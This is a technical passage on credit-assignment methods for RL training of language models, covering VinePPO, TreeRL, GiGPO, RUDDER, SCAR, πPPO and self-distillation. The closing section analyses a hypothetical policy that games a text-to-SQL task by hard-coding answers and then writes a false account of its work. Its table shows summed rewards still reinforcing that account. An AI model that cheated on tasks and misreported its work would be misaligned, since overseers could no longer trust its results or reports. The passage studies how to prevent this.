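$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{8} + \frac{0.125\times 0.875}{8}} \approx 0.19.$$

A rough 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 1.00, so `>` is very probably better, but we don't know by how much. Most choices matter less than this one. If two options differ by 0.1 and both succeed about half the time, reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 takes about 200 continuations from each.

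We turn the estimates into advantages by subtracting the expected reward before the choice. If the policy picks `>` 60% of the time, the expected reward is $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.50$. The advantage is 0.25 for `>` and −0.375 for `>=`.

Sampling $K$ continuations from every position in a response of $T$ tokens requires generating about $KT^2/2$ extra tokens. With eight continuations per position, that is 160,000 tokens for a 200-token response and 400 million for a 10,000-token response. Practical methods therefore test fewer positions or use comparisons available in existing rollouts.

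### Fresh continuations from each step

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces PPO's critic with value estimates from fresh continuations. It divides each response into reasoning steps. At each step boundary, it samples nine continuations of the text so far from the current policy and uses their average reward as the value of that point. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the change in value from the step's start to its end. The policy doesn't train on the continuations, which are used only to estimate values.

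VinePPO was tested on two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on grade-school and competition mathematics. It was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and the other baselines in all four combinations of model and dataset. Each training step took up to five times as long as PPO's on the smaller model and up to twice as long on the larger. But VinePPO needed fewer steps, and it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on the smaller model and two thirds of the time on the larger. The comparison with PPO is good evidence for better credit assignment, because the two methods differ only in how they estimate values. The comparison with GRPO is less even, because VinePPO generated extra continuations on top of the same number of training rollouts.

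Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested the critic directly, using 256 continuations from each point as the reference. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic did little better than chance at picking the best one for most of training. Its errors grew toward the end of a response, while VinePPO's shrank because less of the outcome is undecided by then. Between 70% and 90% of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference. With nine continuations, the standard error at a success rate of 50% would be 0.17, so this accuracy is possible only if many of the values are close to 0 or 1.

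### Tree-shaped sampling

VinePPO uses its extra continuations only to estimate values, while tree-shaped sampling also trains on them. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with six ordinary responses to a prompt. In each response, it finds the two tokens to which the policy gave the lowest probability, ignoring those near the end, and samples two new continuations of the text before each token. This gives 30 complete responses for about as many generated tokens as 16 independent ones, because the branches reuse the text before the fork.

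The value $V$ of a segment between forks is the share of correct answers among the responses that pass through it. Its advantage compares this value with the average for all responses to the prompt and with the value of the segment before it:

$$A = \frac{(V - V_{\text{all}}) + (V - V_{\text{previous}})}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that contain the segment. The division keeps a shared segment from dominating the update just because it appears in several responses.

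Only the second difference isolates the latest choice. Suppose a response has a good start with a value of 0.90, the next segment lowers this to 0.80, and the average for all responses is 0.45. The first difference compares 0.80 with the overall average and gives 0.35, so training on it reinforces a segment that did harm. The second compares 0.80 with the value before the segment and gives −0.10. Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues (2026) prove in *LEAF* that each difference is a valid advantage, so using the first does not distort the average update, but it does add noise from earlier choices.

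The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Independent responses | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 24.7% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.0% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 63.6% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

TreeRL scored higher than the baseline on average for all three models, although GLM4-9B scored lower with TreeRL on two of the six benchmarks. Hou and colleagues matched the number of generated tokens, but TreeRL updated the policy on 480 responses per step and the baseline on 256. Some of the gain may come from training on more responses rather than from better advantages.

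Forking at improbable tokens can also bias the values. Suppose the policy writes `>=` only 10% of the time, and the success rates after the two operators are the ones estimated above. The expected reward before the operator is then 0.69. TreeRL forks there only if the original response contains the unlikely `>=`, and it averages that response with two new ones, so its estimate of the expected reward averages 0.50 instead of 0.69. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its tree search, where the choice of fork depends on earlier results.

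An improbable token may also be a poor place to fork. *EPIG-Tree* notes that the policy may be undecided between two phrasings that earn the same reward, in which case it learns nothing from a fork there.

Forking at a boundary fixed in advance avoids this selection bias. *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) samples several programs for each idea and judges the idea by how all of them perform. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) forks between a model's reasoning and its answer. A text-to-SQL model could write several queries from the same reasoning. If nearly all fail, the reasoning is the more likely cause.

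A branch reuses the text before its fork, so if forks fall at random positions, each branch requires generating only half a response on average. Four responses with two branches each therefore yield 12 responses for about as much generated text as eight separate ones. *R²-Searcher* (2026) derives a similar figure for search agents, about 1.5 times as many rollouts for the same budget. The saving may apply only to generation. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which uses this arrangement of 12 responses, training processes each response separately, including the shared text.

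### Agent runs that reach the same state

Two agents can reach the same web page or room by different routes, whereas two texts that open differently can never become the same text. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use this to compare steps without extra sampling. Their method, GiGPO, runs an agent eight times on the same task and groups all the steps that started from the same environment state. Only that state is held fixed within a group, and the actions and everything after them come from the original runs.

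For each step, GiGPO adds up the rewards from that step onward, discounting each by a factor of $\gamma$ per step of delay. It then subtracts the group's average, and optionally divides by the standard deviation, to get the step's advantage. Finally, it adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole run.

Feng and colleagues give an example from a simulated shop. In one run, the agent opens the wrong item from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another, it moves to the next page of results and never finds the item. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and a purchase earns 1, opening the wrong item has a return of 0.86, opening the right item 0.95 and moving to the next page 0. The advantages before any division are 0.26, 0.35 and −0.60. They rank the three actions correctly, but opening the wrong item still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered.

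The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and on WebShop, the simulated shop. Both GRPO and GiGPO divide by the standard deviation here.

| Model | Test | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.7% |
| | WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| | WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% | 72.8% |

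These gains are more convincing than TreeRL's, because GiGPO used the same number of runs as GRPO and the results are averages over three random seeds. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training step.

GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one step. Many of the large groups early in training came from agents that repeated invalid actions or went in circles. Late in training, most groups had six to eight steps, about one from each run. If all eight runs take the same action from the shared state, the comparison measures only what happened afterwards.

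Recognising a recurring state is harder outside such simulations. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that GiGPO needs a rule for deciding when two states are equivalent. On a live website, changing advertisements could make every visit to a page look new. If no states match, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

### Prefixes that GRPO rollouts already share

Ordinary GRPO rollouts sometimes begin with the same tokens, so a group already contains some forks. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO makes use of them. If a set $\lambda$ of rollouts shares a token and all the text before it, the token's gradient $g$ is the same in each of them. Their updates therefore add up to

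$$\sum_{i\in\lambda} \hat A_i\, g = |\lambda|\,\bar A_\lambda\, g,$$

where $\bar A_\lambda$ is their average advantage. GRPO thus updates the shared text as though its reward were the average reward of the rollouts that contain it. The proof assumes that every token counts equally in the loss and that training makes one update per batch.

Suppose text-to-SQL rollouts A and B are identical until A writes `>` and B writes `>=`. Their GRPO advantages are 1.22 and 0, so the text they share gets an average advantage of 0.61 across the two rollouts, while `>` gets 1.22 and `>=` gets 0. GRPO therefore favours the correct operator, `>`, but based on only one continuation of each.

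Sullivan and Koller counted how often rollouts share a prefix while training DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on mathematics. Rollouts shared a prefix in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. They therefore question the need to add step-level rewards to GRPO.

The counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a group qualifies if just two of its rollouts share their first token. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that the number of matches can only stay the same or fall as the prefix gets longer, so matches are concentrated in stock opening phrases. Suppose two rollouts that have matched so far have a 90% chance of matching on the next token. They then have a 35% chance of sharing their first ten tokens and a 0.5% chance of sharing their first 50. Fewer than one in ten groups of six rollouts would contain a pair that matches for 50 tokens, and rollouts in this experiment could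 run to 4,096 tokens. Sharing increased during training as the policy's responses became more alike.

The proof also describes the update GRPO already makes, so it doesn't reduce the noise from sharing one advantage across a long response. After a rollout's last fork, all its remaining tokens still get the same advantage.

Sullivan and Koller propose dividing each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it. This beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on two small models. The largest average gain over GRPO was from 48.4% to 55.8%, but that model had scored 51.8% before training, so GRPO had made it worse. As in CoRT, the new weight depends on the sampled token, so it can bias the update.

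LEAF instead finds useful forks among ordinary rollouts. It samples eight rollouts, chooses up to two positions where some rollout contained an improbable token, and groups the rollouts whose text is identical up to each position. It then calculates advantages much as TreeRL does. Gerogiannis and colleagues report that LEAF outperforms GRPO at answering questions about speech and translating speech, with the same number of rollouts.

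### What restoring the state makes possible

According to a survey by Zhang, to measure the effect of a choice with such comparisons, we must restore the full state from before the choice, try both options from there and treat the two branches alike afterwards, including using the same continuation policy, length limit and verifier. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the choice's effect.

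That effect is specific to the stated continuation policy. In the SQL example, a policy that always checked its output and corrected the operator might succeed six times out of eight after `>=` as well, in which case the effect would be zero.

If part of the state is missing from the record, even the sign of the effect can be impossible to determine. Zhang proves this with two imaginary worlds, which we can picture as an agent choosing between two tools. A server has a hidden setting that is on or off with equal probability. The agent always uses the first tool when the setting is on and the second when it is off, and every run succeeds, but the text history doesn't record the setting.

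| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| World 1, setting on | Succeeds | Would fail |
| World 1, setting off | Would succeed | Succeeds |
| World 2, setting on | Succeeds | Would succeed |
| World 2, setting off | Would fail | Succeeds |

In the first world, always using the first tool would succeed every time, while always using the second would succeed half the time. In the second world, these success rates are swapped. The first tool's effect relative to the second is therefore +0.5 in the first world and −0.5 in the second. The logs are identical because the agent never makes any of the choices marked "would", so collecting more logs can't show which world the agent is in. Restoring the server with the same setting and trying the other tool would show this.

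GiGPO can have a milder form of this problem because it compares past runs without restoring anything. Two agents may be on the same web page, but one may have read something earlier that makes it both choose a better link and succeed later. GiGPO would credit the link with the whole difference in outcome. Zhang's condition for such comparisons is that, among runs with the same recorded state, the choice of action is unrelated to how well each action would have turned out.

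For text without tools, we can return to a point in a response by giving the policy its partial response as a new prompt, as VinePPO does. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) shows that this doesn't reproduce the original state exactly, because rounding errors depend on how the software groups its calculations. These errors can change which token the policy picks when two are almost equally likely.

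Matteson had Qwen2.5-7B solve grade-school maths problems and estimated the effect of tokens where the model's top two options were close, using four continuations per option. For the first estimates, Matteson resumed generation from the model's stored internal state. Repeating the measurement with the same random seeds changed whether the estimate was positive, zero or negative in 15% of cases when generation resumed from the stored state again, and in 34% when the text was fed back in. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and the errors averaged out to about zero, so they do little harm to training that averages over many tokens. They matter more in a study that picks out individual "critical" tokens. Using software whose rounding doesn't depend on how calculations are grouped removed the differences entirely.

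Restarting an agent from an earlier point requires restoring its environment as well as the text. Any edits the agent has since made to files or databases must be undone, and if it has been interacting with a live website or a human user, restoring the earlier state may be impossible.

### Several rewards on the same branches

The experiments with VinePPO, TreeRL and GiGPO each trained models on one measure of success. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that methods sampling from intermediate points mostly address a single final objective. But we can score each branch with several verifiers. The 16 SQL continuations might score as follows.

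| Reward | After `>` | After `>=` | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Query executes | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 |
| Right result | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.625 |

The policy generates no additional text, so the only extra work is running the verifiers. The three differences suggest that the operator affects only the result, and nobody has to specify in advance which tokens each verifier checks. As with separate value heads, the separate figures change the update only if the developer standardises or combines them differently.

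Branching also works for rewards that depend on the whole response, such as a reward for staying within a length limit. For example, comparing branches might show that opening with a long plan raises the chance of exceeding the limit from 10% to 30%. If two decisions always occur together in the policy's own rollouts, forcing one without the other can separate their effects.

However, a single fork isn't equally useful for every reward. Branches that start at the operator all contain the same opening tags, so comparing them can't show whether those tags mattered. Rollout C lost its format reward at the first token, so finding that fault requires a fork at the start of the response.

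Rare rewards still take many continuations to measure. Suppose a choice raises the chance of earning a reward from 1% to 5%. With eight continuations for each option, there is a 61% chance that none of the 16 earns it, which makes the estimated difference zero. Reducing the standard error to half the true difference takes about 144 continuations for each option, even if eight are enough to measure the common rewards well.

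## Spreading a final score over the steps that led to it

Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute when rewards are rare, and it works only if the environment can return to an earlier state. An alternative that takes less compute is to train a model on finished rollouts to predict how each step changes the expected score. The model can credit every step without generating more text, but its errors become errors in the training signal.

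### Crediting a step with the change in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, turned credit assignment into a prediction problem. They train a network on finished runs to predict the final score from everything that has happened so far. The network is an LSTM, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. If $g_t$ is the predicted score after step $t$, and $g_0 = 0$, the credit for step $t$ is

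$$c_t = g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

Suppose an agent has to find the customers with more than ten orders and earns 1 for the right answer.

| Step | Predicted score afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the tables | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2. Opens an outdated copy of the orders table | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 3. Switches to the current table | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| 4. Runs the query and answers | 0.90 | +0.20 |

The credits add up to 0.90 but the agent earned 1, so RUDDER adds the missing 0.10 as a correction at the end. GRPO would give all four steps the same positive advantage, including the mistake in step 2. The first step's credit looks too large because it includes the agent's chance of success before it did anything. If that chance was 0.40, listing the tables added only 0.10. The 0.40 is the same whatever the agent does first, so it doesn't favour any first step over another.

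For text without tools, a step's credit under exact predictions equals the advantage from a perfect critic with $\lambda = 0$, apart from that constant in the first step. For an agent, the credit also includes luck in how the environment responded to the previous action.

### When the best policy stays the same

Moving reward from the end of a run to earlier steps doesn't change which policy is best as long as each run's total stays the same, because every policy then has the same expected total as before. RUDDER's final correction keeps each run's total the same even when the predictions are poor.

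The guarantee assumes that the learner counts all the rewards from a step onward. For step 2, these are −0.30, 0.50, 0.20 and the correction of 0.10, which add up to 0.50, the final score minus the prediction before the step. The mistake therefore gets a positive value again. This value is right on average, but it contains all the noise from later steps. The learner can avoid that noise only by using each step's own credit alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this works if the expected later credits are zero, which requires accurate predictions. RUDDER's guarantee therefore holds even when the predictions are inaccurate, but in practice its speed depends on their accuracy.

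Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds rewards instead of moving them. The developer assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, and without discounting each step earns an extra

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over a run, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is always zero, the total extra reward depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. With the example's predictions as potentials, starting from 0.40, the four steps receive 0.10, −0.30, 0.50 and 0.30. These are RUDDER's credits, except that they leave out the initial 0.40 and include the correction in the last step.

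The two methods can therefore agree when the potentials are good. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping uses fixed potentials and keeps the late reward, while RUDDER updates its predictions as the policy learns. In a small grid task where only the first two moves mattered, RUDDER learned much faster than three forms of shaping, each tested with three sets of potentials. The advantage was less clear on 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to PPO raised the final score in 29 games and lowered it in 23. The largest gains were in games with long delays.

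Prediction errors can also give credit to a step that deserves none. If the chance of success stays at 0.50 but the prediction moves from 0.45 to 0.55, the step still gets a credit of 0.10. An LSTM reduces this problem because its consecutive predictions share the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. But Arjona-Medina and colleagues also report that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences.

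### Scoring the steps directly

A process reward model gives each intermediate step its own score. This assumes that a step can be judged before the outcome is known. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *SCAR* that detailed human annotations work well as training data but are expensive. Using another language model as the judge is cheaper, but the scores are only as good as that model.

Step scores usually don't add up to the final score, so they can change which policy is best. Suppose a response earns 1 for the right answer and 0.1 for each valid step. A correct solution in four steps earns 1.4, while a wrong one with 20 valid but trivial steps earns 2. Rewarding each step only for how much it changes the estimated chance of success removes the incentive to add trivial steps, because they don't change that chance.

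Even a reward based on changes between steps can fail. Wang found that a small bonus for predicting the next observation came to dominate training for the household-task agents. Each step's bonus was proportional to the change in prediction accuracy from the previous step. The bonuses added up to at most 0.1 over a run, compared with 10 for completing the task.

This looks like potential-based shaping with the accuracy of the agent's own predictions as the potential. That accuracy depends on the policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply. An agent can raise its accuracy by staying where nothing changes. Wang named the study after the "dark room problem", the puzzle of why a creature that minimises surprise doesn't retreat to a dark room.

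The limit on the total didn't help either, because the training code standardised the rewards of individual steps. Four runs of up to 50 steps gave it as many as 200 values to compare. The largest possible result of standardising $n$ values is

$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt n},$$

which is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. Small changes in the bonus from step to step could therefore produce very large advantages.

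At first the agents improved. The four-billion-parameter model completed 34% of its test tasks at training step 25, but none from step 85 on. The eight-billion-parameter model peaked at 41% and fell to zero sooner, at step 65. By then the agents were using all 50 steps of a run without completing the task. Fading out the bonus slowly didn't prevent the collapse. The decline began while the bonus's coefficient was still at about two thirds of its starting value, and the agents didn't recover once it was close to zero. Removing the division by the standard deviation after the collapse didn't help either, because every run was failing and no group contained a success to learn from.

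Wang compared several ways to prevent the collapse on the four-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the bonus | 1.0% |
| Bonus faded out early in training | 40.1% |
| Groups without a success left out | 39.6% |
| Bonus standardised separately, as in GDPO | 31.2% |
| Random bonus with the same variance | 23.4% |
| No division, with the bonus | 51.6% |
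| No division, no bonus | 52.6% |

Most of these figures come from one training run, and test sampling alone gives them a standard error of about 3.4 points, but the large differences are still informative. The random bonus did a lot of harm but didn't cause a collapse, presumably because the policy couldn't learn to earn it. Separate standardisation prevented the collapse but didn't restore performance. Removing the division worked best, but the bonus then made no measurable difference, so it didn't help these agents in any version.

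### Dividing one score among parts of a response

Cao and colleagues credit parts of a response by scoring it with some of the text missing. They divide the response into $N$ units, such as phrases, and let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score when only the units in the set $S$ remain and spaces replace the rest. The credit for unit $i$ is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team:

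$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

A unit's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, over every order in which the units could be added. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not boring" a score of 1, "boring" alone −2, and both "not" alone and an empty text 0. Adding "not" changes the score by 0 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The value of "boring" is the average of −2 and 1, or −0.5. The two values add up to the original score of 1. Because this always holds, rewarding each unit with its Shapley value leaves the best policy unchanged.

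SCAR assumes that the verifier can score incomplete text sensibly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that rules that check only a final answer may not do so. In the text-to-SQL example, rollout B's query returns the wrong result, and blanking out part of it usually leaves a query that fails or is still wrong. If every version earns 0 for the result, every unit gets a credit of 0, including the wrong operator. Applying SCAR to each reward separately also has no direct benefit when the rewards are combined with fixed weights, because the Shapley values of the weighted sum equal the weighted sum of the separate Shapley values. The same is true of a critic's predictions.

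An exact calculation has to score every subset of the units, about a million for 20 units. SCAR instead uses Owen values, which arrange the units in nested groups and, when calculating a unit's credit, add or remove the groups it doesn't belong to whole. The number of subsets to score then grows with the square of the number of units.

Cao and colleagues trained three models with PPO, five times each, and compared SCAR with giving the reward at the end and with spreading it evenly over the tokens. The table gives the average score from the reward model.

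| Task | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the reward evenly gives no information about which tokens mattered, so the comparison with that column is the better test of SCAR's credits. SCAR's advantage was smaller when judge models compared the outputs than it was in the scores. The judges chose SCAR's outputs over those from training with the reward at the end in 61% of comparisons for summaries and 56% for instructions. For summaries, SCAR with phrases as units reached higher scores than the baselines in the same computing time, but SCAR with single tokens was too slow to do this.

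Other methods fit step rewards to the final scores of many finished runs, as the offline method of Jia and colleagues does. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), a simpler approach gives every step an equal share of the score. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Reward*, first reduce each step to a few factors that might matter to the score, such as cost or efficiency. Their method, LaRe, has GPT-4o write a program $\phi$ that computes these factors from the state and action. A small network $f$ then turns the factors into a step reward, and training minimises

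$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(R - \sum_t f(\phi(s_t,a_t))\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $R$ is the score of the whole run.

LaRe assumes that the score is a sum over steps and that the program captures everything relevant. GPT-4o drafts several programs, combines them into an improved one, and corrects it until it runs on sample states, which doesn't show that it measures the right things. Qu and colleagues trained control agents, such as simulated robots, rather than language models. On some tasks, these agents did better than ones trained on the true step rewards.

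The factors don't replace separate verifiers, because only the final score constrains the fit. LaRe is most useful when the developer has a single score and a state that a program can easily describe, such as a robot's position and speed. A half-finished argument is harder for a program to describe.

### Critics that know more, or work at two levels

A critic's task is difficult for long responses because predicting whether a partial solution will succeed requires some idea of how to solve the problem and of what the policy will do next. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by giving the critic other solutions to the same problem. Its method, πPPO, samples eight rollouts per problem. When the critic evaluates one, its input also includes a correct and an incorrect rollout from the other seven, labelled as such. If the other seven are all correct, the input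 includes two of them. If they are all wrong, it includes two of them and the right answer.

The policy never receives this information. The extra rollouts also don't depend on the token the policy is choosing, so the critic's prediction remains a valid baseline. The table gives average accuracy on five competition mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.2% | 48.3% |
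| DAPO | 46.2% | 49.3% |
| PPO | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| πPPO | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| πPPO without the labels | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| πPPO with a much smaller critic | 47.8% | 49.9% |

Removing the labels that showed the critic which solutions were correct eliminated most of the gain over PPO. Training with the smaller critics, which had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, still outperformed PPO with critics as large as the policy.

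Liang, Tang and colleagues checked the predictions against the average result of 256 sampled continuations. Near the end of a response, the mean squared error was about 0.05 for πPPO and 0.15 for PPO. But credit for a single step depends on how much the prediction changes, which is harder to estimate. For the two kinds of steps that made up about 90% of the reasoning, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only about 0.2 for πPPO and near zero for PPO.

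This weakness did limited harm because the experiment set $\lambda$ to 1, which uses each prediction only as a baseline. The agent in the four-step example would again get 0.50 for opening the outdated table. The experiment therefore shows that a more accurate baseline improves training, but not that the critic can identify the wrong step in a successful response.

For agents, *VETTA* uses one critic with two heads. One predicts the outcome before each turn, and the other predicts it before each token. The method gives token $j$ of turn $k$ the advantage

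$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\,\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \bar A^{\text{tok}}_k\big),$$

where $\bar A^{\text{tok}}_k$ is the average token advantage in that turn and $\alpha$ controls the size of the adjustment. The turn's advantage sets the average for the turn, and the token term only shifts credit between its tokens.

| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
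| GiGPO | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| VETTA | 95.5% | 76.0% |

The GRPO and GiGPO figures come from the earlier GiGPO experiments. The VETTA figures are averages over three test runs of one trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. A PPO variant with only turn-level values already reached 94.3% on ALFWorld. The token term mattered more in a WebShop test with a smaller model, where the success rate was 59.8% with turn advantages alone, 67.4% with token advantages alone and 72.8% with the formula above. Simply adding the two advantages gave 55.0%.

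It isn't clear why the token term helps, because *VETTA* also sets $\lambda$ to 1 for tokens, with no discounting. Every token in a turn then has the same future reward, which cancels when the method subtracts the average. Only the critic's predictions remain:

$$A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \bar A^{\text{tok}}_k = \bar V_k - V_{k,j}.$$

Suppose the predictions before three tokens are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The prediction fell after the second token, so that token was a mistake. The adjustments are −0.1, −0.1 and +0.2. The second token gets the same adjustment as the harmless first token, and the third gets a bonus. The token term may improve training in some other way, but it doesn't single out the token that lowered the prediction.

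The critic kept only the first two of the model's 28 layers, which cut the time spent on the critic by about 90%. Agents trained with this smaller critic also did better than those trained with a full-size one.

### Rereading a response with the answer

In on-policy self-distillation, the policy provides its own guidance for each token. It writes a response, then recomputes its predictions for the same text with extra information in the prompt, such as a solution or an error message. Training moves the original predictions toward the informed ones. MRTPO uses a similar replay only to decide where to apply a reward, but in self-distillation the replay also determines which tokens become more likely. *VASPO* (2026) describes the verifier and replay signals as complementary, since the verifier scores the result and the replay provides a preferred distribution for each next token.

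Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. With $x$ as the prompt and $f$ as the feedback, the advantage of a possible next token $v$ is

$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose a reference query lowers the probability of `>=` from 0.40 to 0.02 and raises that of `>` from 0.60 to 0.98. The advantages are −3.0 for `>=` and 0.49 for `>`. SDPO can raise the probability of `>` directly, even if the response contained `>=`. It can also learn from a group of rollouts that all failed, as long as the feedback is useful.

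On programming problems with error messages as feedback, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many responses. In science and tool-use tasks without such feedback, Hübotter and colleagues used a successful rollout as the hint for failed ones. Average accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. SDPO did better in seven of ten comparisons, but most of the average gain came from one model's improvement in chemistry.

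Training toward the informed predictions is a different goal from maximising the reward, so the guarantee for moving rewards along a run doesn't apply. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, explain when the two goals would agree. Let $a_v$ be the probability of token $v$ at some point in the rollouts that go on to succeed, and $b_v$ its probability there in the rollouts that fail. If the chance of success is $p$ before the token and $p_v$ after it, it follows from Bayes' rule that

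$$\frac{a_v}{b_v} = \frac{p_v/(1-p_v)}{p/(1-p)}.$$

The ratio is therefore higher for tokens that make success more likely. In the earlier example, the policy chose `>` 60% of the time, and success rates were 75% after `>` and 12.5% after `>=`. So `>` appears in 90% of successes and 30% of failures, which gives it a ratio of 3. The ratio for `>=` is 0.14, so the ratios rank the two operators correctly. However, a prompt with a helpful hint may not produce the same probabilities as selecting the successful rollouts. It can also make the policy favour the hint's wording or format.

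Nguyen and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. For each solution to a maths problem, another model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. A token's score was the difference between its log-probabilities with the two explanations. If these scores measured credit, correct solutions should have had higher average scores than wrong ones. In pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, the correct one had the higher average 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. A judge model given the same information picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the explanations were informative, but the token probabilities didn't reflect that information.

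They then added the scores to the ordinary advantage in five different ways. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME was between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for training on the final result alone. In a separate analysis, the 10% of tokens where the policy was least certain accounted for more than half of the total size of the token advantages.

On biology questions, the method did much better. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO, using only the right answer as the hint. Correct responses scored higher than wrong ones 81% to 92% of the time, and they recommend checking this before training on such scores. Accuracy rose from 31.5% to 58.3% without a reasoning phase and from 26.3% to 54.3% with one. They didn't compare SDPO with GRPO on these questions, but Hübotter and colleagues did so on questions from the same collection, where Qwen3-8B reached 59.9% with GRPO and 56.8% with SDPO.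 Training on scores that separate right from wrong responses can therefore improve a model without working better than training on the final reward alone.

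## Rewards that change parts of a response they do not judge

Sometimes a developer knows in advance which part of a response a reward applies to. For example, a reward for stating the right level of confidence applies only to the sentence that states it. Training on that reward can still change the rest of the response, which matters most when one part is supposed to report truthfully on another.

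### How a reward spreads

Suppose a model answers a text-to-SQL prompt with reasoning, a query and a short account of how it wrote the query, and a verifier scores only the query. The reward can change the reasoning and the account in three ways.

The most direct is the shared advantage, through which a correct query makes the account after it more likely, whatever the account says.

Earlier text also influences later text. The reasoning helps determine which query the policy writes, so it should get some of the credit for a correct query, but the account comes after the query and should get none.

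Finally, the same weights produce every token. Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ updates only the query's tokens, with advantage $A$. The log-probability of the account then changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{query})\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{account}).$$

Unless the two gradients are exactly perpendicular, the account becomes more or less likely even though no reward reached its tokens.

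A mask lets the developer choose which tokens a reward affects, much as the graph in factored policy gradients does for the parts of an action. A mask gives each token either all of a reward's advantage or none of it, whereas MRTPO's graded weights give every token at least half. Agent training already uses masks to exclude text the model didn't write, and *What Broke & Why* recommends masking tool results and retrieved passages for this reason.

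Masking stops a reward from affecting unrelated text through the shared advantage. But it also removes credit from earlier tokens that contributed to the reward, such as the reasoning that led to a correct query. Even with a mask, updates to the shared weights can still change how the model writes the masked parts.

### A correct result with a false account

Suppose the task reward is 1 if the query returns the right customers, and a judge gives the account 1 if it is honest and 0 if it isn't. In one rollout, the policy cheats by typing in the names of the right customers, then writes that it counted their orders. The table compares the advantage its account gets from GRPO on the summed rewards with the advantage it gets from the honesty reward alone.

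| Rollout | Task | Honesty | Account's advantage, summed rewards | Account's advantage, honesty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, hides it | 1 | 0 | 0.26 | −0.50 |
| Real query, honest account | 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.50 |
| Query fails, account claims success | 0 | 0 | −0.78 | −0.50 |
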